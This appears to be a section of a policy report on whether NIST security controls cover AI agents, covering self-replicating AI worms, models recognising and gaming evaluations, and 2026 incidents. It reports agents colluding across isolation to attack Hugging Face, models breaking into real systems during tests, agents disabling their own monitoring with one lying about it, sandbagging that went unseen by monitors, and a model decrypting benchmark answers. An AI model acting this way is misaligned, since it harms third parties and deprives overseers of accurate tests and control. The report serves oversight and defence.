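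The last assumption is that someone is responsible for the system. Incident handling under IR-4 includes containing an incident and removing its cause, but an organisation can do this only on machines it controls. Once copies have spread, each owner can remove the local one, but nobody is responsible for finding them all. Some owners, such as households with infected television boxes, have no control catalogue. NIST, NSA and CISA issued guidance in October 2026 that includes a practice on copies of weights, but the guidance is voluntary and addressed to those who train models.

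Slow detection makes this worse. Air and colleagues put each replication at 30 to 60 minutes and cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intrusion. Zhou and Freeman expect a replicator on household devices to be much slower, taking days to double. Even if it doubled every three days, one copy would become about ten in the time the median company takes to detect an intrusion.

### Whether the old controls are enough

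The case for the existing controls rests on how these systems spread. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) argues that segmenting networks, revoking credentials, isolating infected machines and patching would still break the paths that Guan and colleagues' worm uses. SP 800-53 already includes all of these controls. The 2026 experiments depended on known vulnerabilities, exposed login details or an open port, which a competent administrator would try to eliminate regardless of AI. Replication is also conspicuous. Air and colleagues list large file transfers, unusual GPU use, new model servers and network scanning as signs, but add that the first three are routine at companies that work with AI.

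The lack of an owner is not new either. Nobody was responsible for every machine infected by WannaCry, a worm that disrupted Britain's health service in 2017, and defenders stopped conventional worms without such an owner. On this view, a control headed "Autonomous Replication" would mostly repeat instructions that organisations have had for 20 years and have often failed to follow.

That failure is also the main reason to doubt that the old controls will be enough in practice. A patch for the vulnerability behind WannaCry had been available for months before the worm appeared, and installing it was enough to protect a machine from WannaCry. Guan and colleagues' worm can look for another weakness on the same machine, and it can use a new advisory before many organisations have installed the patch. A monthly patching schedule that was tolerable against older worms might be too slow against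 this one. An organisation could set a shorter deadline for updates under SI-2.

The opposing case is stronger for replication that involves no break-in. If a model earns or steals money, passes a provider's identity check and runs downloadable weights on a rented server, the organisation where it started may have nothing left to control. Adding an entry to SP 800-53 would do little about this, because it would not bind most cloud providers or any household. Better checks on cloud customers, and security requirements for cheap devices, would address it more directly.

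An AI system's ability to copy itself is also dangerous only in combination with other factors. According to a 2025 study described in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, a system's autonomy, persistence, objectives and access matter far more than whether it can start another copy. This supports putting effort into controlling what agents may access. It is less reassuring about worms, because someone who wants a worm to spread can supply the objective.

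Current evidence suggests that, inside a well-run organisation, the old controls would probably stop the kinds of replication demonstrated so far, provided the organisation treats its AI agents as possible insider threats. This is still an inference, because the 2026 experiments used deliberately vulnerable targets and so did not measure how much the controls help. The evidence also suggests that the controls' assumptions about boundaries and ownership fail outside such organisations, and that adding more controls to the catalogue would not restore them.

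A better experiment would compare the same worm on the same network under different conditions: with the vulnerabilities left in place, with the Moderate baseline applied, and with that baseline plus controls that treat AI agents as insiders. The most useful result would be the average number of new working copies that each copy makes before someone removes it:

R = machines each copy attacks × chance of success on each

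If R, the average number of new copies each copy makes, stays above 1, the number of copies tends to grow. If it stays below 1, the outbreak eventually dies out, after an average of 1 ÷ (1 − R) copies including the original. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each copy attacks ten machines and succeeds on 20 per cent of them, so that R is 2. If segmentation halves the number of machines each copy can reach and faster patching halves its chance of success, R falls to 0.5 and an outbreak averages two copies in total, even though neither control is perfect.

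If the Moderate baseline alone brought R well below 1, the case for a new control would be weak. If R fell that far only with insider controls added, NIST could change the baseline's assumption about insiders without writing a new control. The experiment would have to include stronger models and a worm that tries to hide, since a baseline that stops a small, noisy worm might not stop its successors.

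Researchers need a different test for rented servers. With the providers' consent, they would measure how long a copy can pay its bills and keep its accounts open. RepliBench tests the steps in simplified form, and Palisade's chain ran for less than three hours. Neither shows whether a copy could keep running for a month once a provider had a reason to look for it.

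## Tests of evaluation awareness and controls that are checked by testing

Experiments on replication, like most tests of AI models, are informative only if a model behaves in them as it would elsewhere. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, measured how well models can tell tests from real use. They gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts of both kinds, drawn from 61 datasets, and asked how likely each was to come from a test.

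The score is the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more likely to be a test than a random real one, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect discrimination scores 1. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, compared with 0.92 for a simple human baseline. Both models and people spotted tests more easily in transcripts of agents at work than in ordinary chats.

Asking a model whether it is being tested raises the possibility of a test, so a model that answers correctly might never have wondered about it unprompted. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) repeats the task on open models alongside several other measures. Only one pair of measures was significantly correlated, so a model's score on one is a poor guide to its score on another.

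Anthropic asked a similar question about its own tests in June 2026. According to the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, the model could tell wholly invented conversations from real ones. When the testers built a scenario from a real coding session, or ran it in a working coding environment, whether the model could tell it from real use depended on which measure they used.

### Reading the reasoning

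Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and testers can search this reasoning for mentions of being tested. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, did this with Claude Sonnet 3.7 in 2025. The model appeared to recognise that it was being tested in many of the scenarios, and sometimes identified exactly what the test was for.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has some of the most detailed recent figures. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks that its employees had given to earlier models, kept each conversation up to its last turn, and had GPT-6 Astra and the older GPT-5.6 Sol write a new ending. Another model simulated the software tools' responses. Apollo ran its own tests on Astra.

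| Model | Setting | Share of runs with stated awareness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum reasoning effort | Apollo's tests | 50.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra, one level lower | Apollo's tests | 41.1% |
| GPT-5.5, same level | Apollo's tests | 27.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's simulated coding work | 9.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's simulated coding work | 2.8% |
| Several models | The original coding work | 0.76% |
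| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic's automated audits | About 6% |

Astra's rate of evaluation awareness ranges from 9.6 to 50.6 per cent depending on the test and how long the model reasons, so an assessor cannot look up a single awareness rate for a model. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way, because Astra showed so much awareness and Apollo had so little time for testing.

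These figures count only the recognition that a model writes down. OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning was less likely than its predecessor's to contain incriminating information, so Astra's not mentioning a test is weaker evidence that it didn't recognise one. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* suggests that Astra may be choosing not to mention tests it has recognised. This is speculation, but a low rate of stated recognition can't rule it out.

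### Changing the internal signal

Researchers can also examine a model's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes as it processes text. They record activations on prompts that mention testing and on matched prompts that do not, then take the difference. They can use the resulting direction as a probe by measuring how strongly it shows up in the activations for other text. They can also add or subtract it while the model runs, which is called steering.

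*Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* reports probe results suggesting that evaluation awareness rises steadily with size across 15 models, from 0.27 billion to 70 billion parameters. Anthropic found internal signs of suspected testing in about 29 per cent of Claude Mythos Preview transcripts from its main behavioural tests, according to the third-party summary *Evaluation Awareness*.

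Anthropic's figure for its newest model is higher, though it may not be comparable. A judge model scores each audit transcript from 1 to 10, and a score of 6 or more means that internal awareness of a test is connected to a concrete choice. cheema (2026) notes in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that 43 per cent of transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5, 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 per cent for Opus 5. But cheema objects that Anthropic says little or nothing about whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

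Steering a model's internal representations is the most direct way to test whether evaluation awareness affects its behaviour. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes an Anthropic system card reporting that the company suppressed a direction linked to this awareness during its audits. The model mentioned testing less often, and its misaligned behaviour increased moderately. An Apollo talk, *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, describes the same pattern, with the caution that questions about causation remain open.

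One of those questions is whether steering simply damages the model. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that strong steering can degrade performance generally, and a damaged model might misbehave for reasons unrelated to tests. The study of open models checked for this in Llama 3.1 8B. Steering along the awareness direction changed the model's behaviour on three tasks, while steering along random directions with matched strength did not, and general accuracy fell only modestly. This is good evidence that the awareness direction causally affects behaviour in this one small model.

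Telling a model that it is not being tested can have a larger effect than steering. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a model that produces a marker more often when a prompt looks like a test. Telling it that the scenario was not an evaluation almost eliminated the marker. Telling it that it was in deployment had a much weaker effect, perhaps because developers can also test a model in deployment.

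### Evidence that recognition often changes little

A model may recognise a test without changing its behaviour. Anthropic found that this recognition had only modest effects on Claude Sonnet 5's behaviour. *Verbalized vs Behavioral Eval-Awareness in Frontier and Frontier-Adjacent Reasoning Models* (Jonnalagadda, 2026) cites an experiment in which Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff inserted sentences about being tested into the reasoning of open models, or removed such sentences. Both changes had a limited effect on the models' behaviour.

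The apparent conflict with the steering results probably arises because the two kinds of experiment change different things. Deleting a sentence from the reasoning leaves in place the prompt that revealed the test, and probably the internal signal too. A post on related experiments, *Eval related prompt cues predicted refusal shifts across 32k*, supports this explanation. In about 32,000 runs on six models, prompt framing predicted changes in refusals more reliably than awareness stated in the reasoning did. Stated awareness still has some use as a warning. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites studies that link spontaneous mentions of testing to more refusals and inflated safety scores.

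The effect also differs between closely related models. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports an independent tester's runs of Claude models in an environment that tempts them to cheat, with and without an opening line announcing a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating from 34 to 7 per cent of runs, but Fable 5.1's only from 57 to 53 per cent. The tester calls the work, which took a couple of days, very tentative, and it covers a single environment, but the drop for Fable 5.2 is hard to dismiss as noise.

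Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes a test of finding obscure information on the web. In some runs, the model worked out which test it was taking and decrypted the answers. *Should unreasonable beliefs count as alignment failures?* lists several other works on this kind of misbehaviour, including "Models May Behave Worse When Eval Aware" by Rajamanoharan and Nanda. A model that thinks nothing is at stake may be careless, and the test then overstates the danger.

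### What assessors test

Under SP 800-53A, NIST's volume of assessment procedures, assessors examine, interview and test. Testing means running a mechanism or activity under set conditions and comparing its actual behavior with its expected behavior. Assessors can treat the system as a closed box or use detailed knowledge of its internals. Both approaches assume that the object does not detect the test, or that detecting it would not change its behavior, which is a safe assumption for a firewall.

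Much of the assessment of an AI system doesn't involve the model, so evaluation awareness doesn't affect it. For example, an assessor can check that an agent's machine can't send large files out of the network by trying to send one, and can check the agent's permissions by reading the settings.

Evaluation awareness makes it hard to test controls that depend on what a model chooses to do, such as an instruction to get a person's approval before deleting data. OpenAI's coding agent has a safeguard called Auto-review, in which a second model can block a risky command. When OpenAI tested how agents react to a block, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get round it in 5 per cent of runs at maximum effort, and GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI built this test after Astra's training, so Astra could not have practised on it, but could still have recognised it as a test. Interviewing staff would not settle this, because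 they know how they supervise the agent but not what it would do unsupervised.

A publisher can respond to a new attack by adding a control, but an extra control would not make a model's test results more reliable. If NIST added a control requiring organisations to check their models for evaluation awareness, assessors would have to test the models, and a model might recognise that test too. OpenAI found that Astra, when told to underperform, could do so without its monitors noticing. Even if assessors could measure evaluation awareness accurately, they could use the measurement only to decide how far to discount their other results, and they would still need a rule for doing so.

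### Correcting a test result

Suppose a model breaks a rule in 5 per cent of real cases. It recognises 80 per cent of tests and always behaves well in those. Testers then see violations only in the 20 per cent of tests that it does not recognise:

observed rate = true rate × (1 − share of tests recognised) = 5% × 0.2 = 1%

Suppose testers run 300 tests and see no violations. A standard rule of thumb puts the upper limit on the violation rate, with 95 per cent confidence, at about 3 divided by the number of tests. The limit on the observed rate is therefore about 3 ÷ 300, or 1 per cent. The limit on the true rate is about 5 per cent (1 per cent ÷ 0.2), because only 60 of the 300 tests were informative. Lowering that limit to 1 per cent would take 1,500 tests.

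The calculation assumes that the model is equally likely to recognise a test however tempting it is to break the rule. Suppose instead that all violations come from the most tempting half of cases, and that the model recognises every test in that half and 60 per cent of the rest. It would still recognise 80 per cent of tests overall, but testers would see no violations however many tests they ran. Something like this may already be happening, because most of Claude Sonnet 5's mentions of being tested came in the most extreme scenarios.

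It also assumes that the model never mistakes real use for a test. OpenAI's figure of 0.76 per cent suggests that such mistakes are rare in ordinary coding, though it covers only those that models write down. If a model made the mistake in 10 per cent of real cases and behaved well in them, the limit would fall from 5 to 4.5 per cent. The mistake can also lead a model to behave badly. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models, told that they were in a simulation, broke into real systems.

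Finally, the model might not behave perfectly in the tests it recognises. Let k be its violation rate in recognised tests divided by its rate in unrecognised ones:

observed rate = true rate × (1 − r + r × k)

Here r is the share of tests recognised. The table keeps r at 80 per cent and takes two values of k from peralice's experiment.

| Behaviour in recognised tests | k | Observed rate if the true rate is 5% | Limit on the true rate after no violations in 300 tests |
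|---|---|---|---|
| Always good | 0 | 1.0% | 5.0% |
| Like Fable 5.2 | 0.21 | 1.8% | 2.7% |
| Like Fable 5.1 | 0.93 | 4.7% | 1.1% |
| Twice as many violations | 2 | 9.0% | 0.6% |

The borrowed values are rough, since being told about a test differs from noticing one, and the models may have recognised some of the unannounced tests too. But the table supports cheema's complaint, because a model that recognises 80 per cent of tests could need a fivefold correction or almost none, and an assessor cannot tell which from the awareness rate alone.

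The same method helps show whether evaluation awareness could explain the difference between OpenAI's two models. In the simulated coding work, OpenAI's monitor flagged 34 serious misbehaviours by Astra and 73 by Sol. If Sol recognised only the 2.8 per cent of tasks that it said were tests, Astra would have to have recognised about 55 per cent, and behaved well in all of them, for the two to have the same underlying rate of misbehaviour. Astra said it recognised a test in 9.6 per cent of tasks. Some real improvement therefore seems likely, although unspoken awareness could account for part of the gap.

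### Changing the rules of assessment

Publishers could change the assessment procedures instead of the controls, for example by requiring more realistic tests. In the preliminary study *Rephrasing reduces eval awareness*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 could generally no longer recognise mathematics questions as tests after they were rewritten. OpenAI measured realism directly by showing a model a real transcript and a simulated one and asking which was real. The model chose the simulated one 42.6 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected if it could not tell them apart.

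Realism is easiest in tests of everyday work and hardest in tests of rare, dangerous situations, where it matters most. The UK AI Security Institute simulated difficult cybersecurity tests in which Astra appeared to have internet access, and Astra sometimes correctly spotted flaws in the simulation. Real internet access removes some of those flaws but puts outsiders at risk. In the institute's July test of Claude Mythos 5, the model's unsanctioned actions affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). A realism requirement would also need rechecking with each new model, because a test that fools one model may not fool its successor.

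Evidence from deployment avoids the problem of artificial tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that, in monitoring of the company's own use, fewer than 0.01 per cent of completions showed the model working around safety checks or starting helper agents with permission checks disabled. An assessor would need about 30,000 real tasks with no detected violations to support an upper limit of 0.01 per cent on the violation rate. A widely used agent could feasibly supply that many. If the monitor detects only half of violations, the limit doubles to 0.02 per cent.

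However, deployment evidence arrives after people have started to rely on the model, and it provides little information about situations that have not yet come up. A staged release reduces the first problem. OpenAI, for instance, restricted internal use of Astra before making it more widely available to staff. Monitoring might itself make a model behave better, but that is harmless as long as the monitoring continues.

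The easiest change is to require test results to include how often the model showed awareness of being tested. OpenAI suggests treating tests in which a model reasons about how it will be graded or monitored much like contaminated tests, which the model saw in training. Anthropic went further with Claude Haiku 4.5 and withheld the full results of one set of tests because it did not trust them to represent the model's real behaviour (quoted in Willison, 2025).

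Assessors could also discard the runs in which a model mentions a test. OpenAI did this for its simulated coding work and found about 57 per cent fewer serious flags for Astra than for Sol, close to the 53 per cent reduction in the full set. But this removes only the runs in which the model states its awareness. In the earlier example, the model recognised 240 of 300 tests. If it mentioned the test in half of those 240 runs, 180 runs would remain after discarding and the limit would appear to be 1.7 per cent, although the true rate could still be 5 per cent. Anthropic has chosen case studies from runs without stated awareness and acknowledges that this is far from conclusive.

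A better reporting rule would cover the effect of awareness as well as its frequency. Developers could run part of each test twice, once with a line announcing the test and once without, as peralice did, and publish both results. Any organisation that can write a prompt could do this, though the comparison would miss reactions to subtler cues. Suppressing the internal signal would be more informative, but it requires access to the model's activations, which most organisations that buy AI services lack.

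Outside reviewers may also be unable to measure how much evaluation awareness affects test results. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* lists "Evaluation awareness may be more prevalent than we believe" among the limitations of its argument about misalignment. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* on the report alone, so they could not rerun a test with the awareness signal suppressed. METR expects different terms for future reviews. A rule that requires developers to report the effect of awareness would be much stronger if it also gave assessors enough access to check what developers report.

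## Incidents of 2026 and the revisions that followed

In the summer of 2026, several AI developers and testers disclosed that agents had attacked real systems during tests. As case reports rather than planned studies of security controls, these incidents give some idea of whether the control catalogues lacked the right control or the organisations failed to apply one that was listed.

### The incidents

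OpenAI's case was the largest. On 8 July it started tens of thousands of agents on a benchmark of hacking skill, intending to isolate them from one another. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Many of the agents that first looked for ways to cheat had been given impossible tasks. METR thinks the main purpose of the attack was to learn how the benchmark scored them. The agents joined in even though they recognised that it was outside their assigned tasks.

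After OpenAI disclosed the break-in, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet, and identified three incidents in which a model had got into an organisation's real systems. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in tests built by an outside partner, Irregular, had left a connection open. TechSpot counts six runs across the three incidents, or about one in 23,500. The rate among runs with an open connection may be much higher, since Anthropic counted every run that might have had one.

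In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, dating from January, in transcripts that its first search had missed. Even the developer took about seven months to notice the incident, a delay that the simple model of revision lag leaves out. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had deliberately allowed internet access to see what the models could do. According to its *Incident Report*, agents acted against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs of a single challenge. Claude Mythos 5 accounted for nine of the ten, in 43 runs. The tenth was among the other 79 runs and presumably involved an OpenAI model, since *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that models from both Anthropic and OpenAI were involved.

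In the last case, which took place inside OpenAI, the company described in October two occasions when agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI thought the behaviour might be harmless over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation, according to the ABC News report *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

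### Which controls failed

The table compares each case with SP 800-53. None of these organisations is a US agency required to apply the catalogue, so a "listed" control is only one they could have looked up. The last column shows how much confidence the published reports support.

| Case | What failed | Nearest listed control | Type of failure | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | Isolation of agents from one another | Information flow (AC-4) | Absent or misconfigured | Medium |
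| Anthropic's four incidents | Separation of the tests from the internet | Boundary protection (SC-7) | Absent or misconfigured | High |
| UK AISI's test | Limits on what agents could reach online | Deny by default (SC-7(5)) | Absent, by choice | Medium |
| OpenAI agents and monitoring | Protection of the monitoring from the agents | Protection of audit information (AU-9) | In place and failed | Low |

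Anthropic's entry is the most certain because the company says the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

The Hugging Face entry is less certain. The agents communicated through a shared store of software packages. METR, which set out to explain the agents' behaviour rather than OpenAI's network, understands that the product was not designed to keep its users' activity separate. That suggests a missing control, but OpenAI did run the agents in separate environments, so one could argue that isolation was in place and failed. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) supports the view that a control was missing. It reports that experts found both technical controls and outside monitoring lacking in the test environments AI companies used that summer. SP 800-53 has a control for finding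 hidden channels of this kind, SC-31, "Covert Channel Analysis", but NIST does not include it in any baseline.

UK AISI's case differs because open internet access was standard in its cyber tests at the time, and the Institute accepted the known risk for the sake of realism. Another listed control, system monitoring, did work. The security team noticed unusual data leaving the research systems on 28 July and contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, although the agents had been active before anyone noticed.

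How to classify the weakened monitoring depends on what the agents had permission to change. If they got around a restriction, a control was in place and failed. If their accounts were permitted to change the monitoring settings, the failure was one of least privilege and belongs with the absent controls.

No case appears under "no listed control applied", partly because of the method. The catalogue has 1,196 entries, many in general wording, so a generous coder can match almost any failure to one of them. The table also classifies cases by the barrier that should have held, not by the agent's decision to go beyond its task. The catalogue has very little that covers that decision. PL-4, "Rules of Behavior", applies to individuals who use a system, and the rules of engagement in CA-8(2) are for human red teams. For this reason, a strict coder could put all four cases under "no listed control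 applied".

The two readings lead to different remedies. If organisations failed to apply controls they already knew about, better enforcement would help far more than new catalogue entries. McKerchar takes this view in *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, arguing that security fundamentals known for three decades still decide the outcome. He works for Sophos, which sells security products, but Anthropic's account of the misconfiguration supports his view.

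Anthropic nevertheless treats isolation as only one of several necessary layers and thinks the models should have behaved properly when it failed. A practical reason to agree is that a stray internet connection in an ordinary test environment might go unused for years, whereas in each of Anthropic's seven runs a model worked actively towards a goal for about 10 to 34 hours. An organisation may not be able to tolerate the rate of configuration errors it previously accepted when such a model is running in the environment.

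Anthropic also tested which monitors would have caught its incidents. Its new live monitors, which can block an action, caught the behaviour reliably. The filters on its public model Fable 5 would have blocked all three of the incidents it studied in depth, and the filters in its coding product would have blocked two. New monitors that read a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led the monitor to classify the environment as simulated. These results are useful evidence about a kind of control that few lists describe, but they come from known cases, and a developer can be expected to do well on incidents it has just studied.

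*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found much the same problem in simulated replications of UK AISI's test. Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for concluding that its targets were simulated, and it often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. In the original incident, it had also mistaken real people for part of the test, or at least had written as if they were.

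### How far the accounts can be trusted

Four cases are too few to estimate a failure rate, and they overrepresent organisations that looked for incidents and disclosed them. Nearly all the facts come from the parties involved. METR, the main outside source, had three investigators on OpenAI's premises for six days. OpenAI could redact non-public information, and METR says it was conscious of not wanting to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future. METR stands by its conclusions and states that, apart from the redactions noted in its report, OpenAI removed nothing important to those conclusions.

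OpenAI's planned remedies were outside METR's scope, which is the larger gap for a study of controls. The Decoder reports that METR wants full investigations to establish which safeguards were active and whether the planned remedies would address the root causes. Anthropic has agreed to an outside investigation of its four incidents, with an initial term of eight weeks and access to staff and transcripts.

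First accounts can also change. In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures and reported that Claude seemed to have attacked real targets because it believed they were part of a simulation. After a fuller analysis, it concluded that the models had been reckless and had been biased towards interpreting the evidence in ways that let them continue. It now thinks its claims about what Claude believed were too strong, given that they were based on what Claude wrote. Both accounts include the misconfiguration, so the table entry still holds, but anyone who revised a control list in early August would have had only part of the explanation.

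### What the developers and testers changed

The table counts days from 13 July, the end of the period that METR examined.

| Response | Date | Days after 13 July |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic announces new security measures | 31 August 2026 | 49 |
| OpenAI's guidelines on safety cases for training | 28 September 2026 | 77 |
| NIST, NSA and CISA key practices | 16 October 2026 | 95 |
| Companies' deadline for safety teams and auditors | 31 December 2026 | 171 |
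| Minimum standards for internal controls due | 31 January 2027 | 202 |
| Change to SP 800-53 | None by 5 December 2026 | 145 so far |

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) came first. The company hardened its model training and testing environments, monitored them more thoroughly, and set requirements that outside partners must meet before running unreleased models without cyber safeguards. These requirements address the cause of the four incidents most directly, because one partner had built the environments where all four took place.

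Anthropic also added tests based on the incidents. In one, the only solution to a hacking exercise lies outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80 per cent of runs, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions in roughly 30 per cent. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about what the improvement means for real systems.

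UK AISI stopped giving models open internet access by default in its cyber tests, and its *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) refers to extensive work on sandboxing and monitoring. For the tests behind its *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), UK AISI used language models to simulate the whole environment, so no action could reach anyone real. This sacrificed some realism for safety, which makes sense after July. Astra attempted unsanctioned attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models.

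OpenAI's response concerned the pace of development as well as its test environments. In August it announced that it could no longer rule out that one of its models had "Critical" cyber capabilities, the level at which its Preparedness Framework requires safeguards even during development. Acting when a capability cannot be ruled out is more cautious than waiting for proof, and it moves the burden of proof towards the developer. Bilge (2026), in *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI*, cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI had meanwhile dismantled its Preparedness team, which judged whether models reached such levels. Bilge writes for a group that campaigns for limits on AI, but the concern is fair, since a threshold is of little use unless someone competent is assigned to apply it.

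The following month, OpenAI proposed that developers be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* sets out initial guidelines on technical safeguards, operations and incident investigation. OpenAI aspires for the documentation to amount to a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting, but doubts that such cases can yet be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. The proposal extends scrutiny to training, which most of the older lists hardly address.

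### The October key practices

On 16 October 2026, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*. It contains ten practices in five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. It is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision.

#### Control incidents and near-misses

The agencies define a control incident as one in which an agent takes "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the explicit or implicit limits its operator set on its task, or the measures that keep it under human oversight. "Uninstructed" means neither the operator nor an adversary directed the action.

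An older CISA definition, used for an exercise reported by SecurityWeek, described an AI incident as one that endangers the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system or of related systems and information. *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (Nelson, 2026) reports that, as late as May 2026, NIST's working definition, which a CISA playbook also used, fitted cases in which AI was the victim or target. In a control incident, the AI system is the source. The agencies note that such an incident may not be a cybersecurity incident, for example if an agent makes an unauthorised payment.

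The new definition fills part of the gap left by NIST's taxonomy of attacks. It would cover an agent that copied itself with no attacker involved, but it excludes cases where an attacker's hidden instructions direct the agent.

The word "implicit" matters for Anthropic's cases because its prompts told the models to break into a machine without stating which systems were in scope. An operator who recognised only explicit limits could have denied that a control incident had occurred. OpenAI's weakened monitoring is harder to classify because the agents treated routine instructions as permission, and someone has to judge what those instructions allowed.

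The agencies do not define "significant". They leave standard severity scores to future work and, for now, advise each organisation to set its own criteria. Stevens and colleagues found the same problem in the US tax rules. Two companies could therefore count the same event differently, which would make any future comparison of incident numbers doubtful.

A near-miss is an event that did not become a control incident but carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming one. A test run in which the model accidentally had internet access but never misused it would presumably qualify. If Anthropic and Irregular had looked for such runs in January, they might have closed the connection months before the later incidents.

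#### References to older guidance

The agencies tie their advice to two NIST documents, the Cybersecurity Framework and the incident response guide SP 800-61. Ten of the 13 items numbered 1.1 to 2.3 are tagged with an outcome from the Framework, two cite only SP 800-61, and item 1.3 cites no older document.

Under item 1.3, organisations should give agents instructions that clearly state the scope of the task and any restrictions. The incidents give mixed support for this advice. When Anthropic reran parts of the Opus 4.7 transcripts with added clues that the attack was unauthorised, the model went ahead significantly less often. With Mythos 5, clearer signs that the environment was real made little difference until the evidence was unambiguous. The agents at Hugging Face already recognised that they were out of scope. Clear instructions take little effort and are worth giving, but they cannot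 replace a barrier.

A tag also does not mean that the older framework contained the same advice. Item 1.4, for example, advises organisations to find and restrict the ways an agent could persist or communicate without authorisation, especially channels for copying model weights or running a model unmonitored. Its two tags refer to outcomes about assessing risk and protecting networks from unauthorised access. Neither outcome mentions weights, so an organisation could have worked carefully through the Cybersecurity Framework without considering them.

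Item 1.4 is the closest thing in NIST's documents to a control for autonomous replication. It came 19 months after the Fudan experiments and five months after Palisade's. METR describes the Hugging Face attack as being about scoring, not copying weights, so the agencies went beyond the most prominent incident with this item. It covers both the moment weights leave the developer's machines and copies that run unnoticed on them. It offers less against an agent that installs a downloadable model on someone else's server. Because the document is voluntary, the revision lag for replication has not ended.

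Item 1.8 also has tags, but it changes an assumption behind the controls. NIST's baselines for SP 800-53 assume no insider threat, whereas under item 1.8 organisations should design their security on the expectation that agents will frequently find and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities. That expectation may be the most useful part of the document for a reader who already has a control catalogue, because it affects how strictly to apply nearly every entry.

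Other advice has clear precedents. The strict list of permitted network connections in item 1.5 is default deny. Independent auditors resemble the independent testers of CA-8(1), and the larger role for executives in restarting a project resembles that of the senior official who authorises a system under SP 800-53. Guidance on AI agents also already existed. The law firm Covington (2026) describes guidance released in spring 2026 that warned of agents pursuing goals in unintended ways. TechInformed reports that the same guidance recommended giving each agent its own cryptographic identity and refusing access to any agent missing from a register. Hengesbaugh (2026) writes in *Thought for the week* that an industry coalition had published a framework for AI incidents in 2025, but that few organisations had updated their response plans.

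*Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (Hale, 2026) lists all ten headings, and none concerns a model's ability to recognise tests. The agencies do address monitoring, and Johnson reports that they caution against relying only on AI systems to watch other AI systems. METR's president had told Congress that frontier companies relied almost entirely on such monitoring because of the volume of data. METR similarly had to hand much of its analysis of the Hugging Face transcripts to AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable. The agencies' advice may also become harder to follow. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that let a monitor catch a misbehaving agent are weakening.

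#### How quickly the agencies acted

The practices were published 95 days after 13 July, faster than the 176 days NIST took to issue IA-13 after the 2023 email intrusion, but the 95 days do not include earlier work. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), presented on 14 May at a NIST workshop with more than 400 participants, notes that the AI Action Plan of July 2025 had already called for AI to be part of incident response. Counted from the Action Plan, the practices took about 15 months. A publisher can respond to an incident much faster if it is already working on the subject when the incident occurs.

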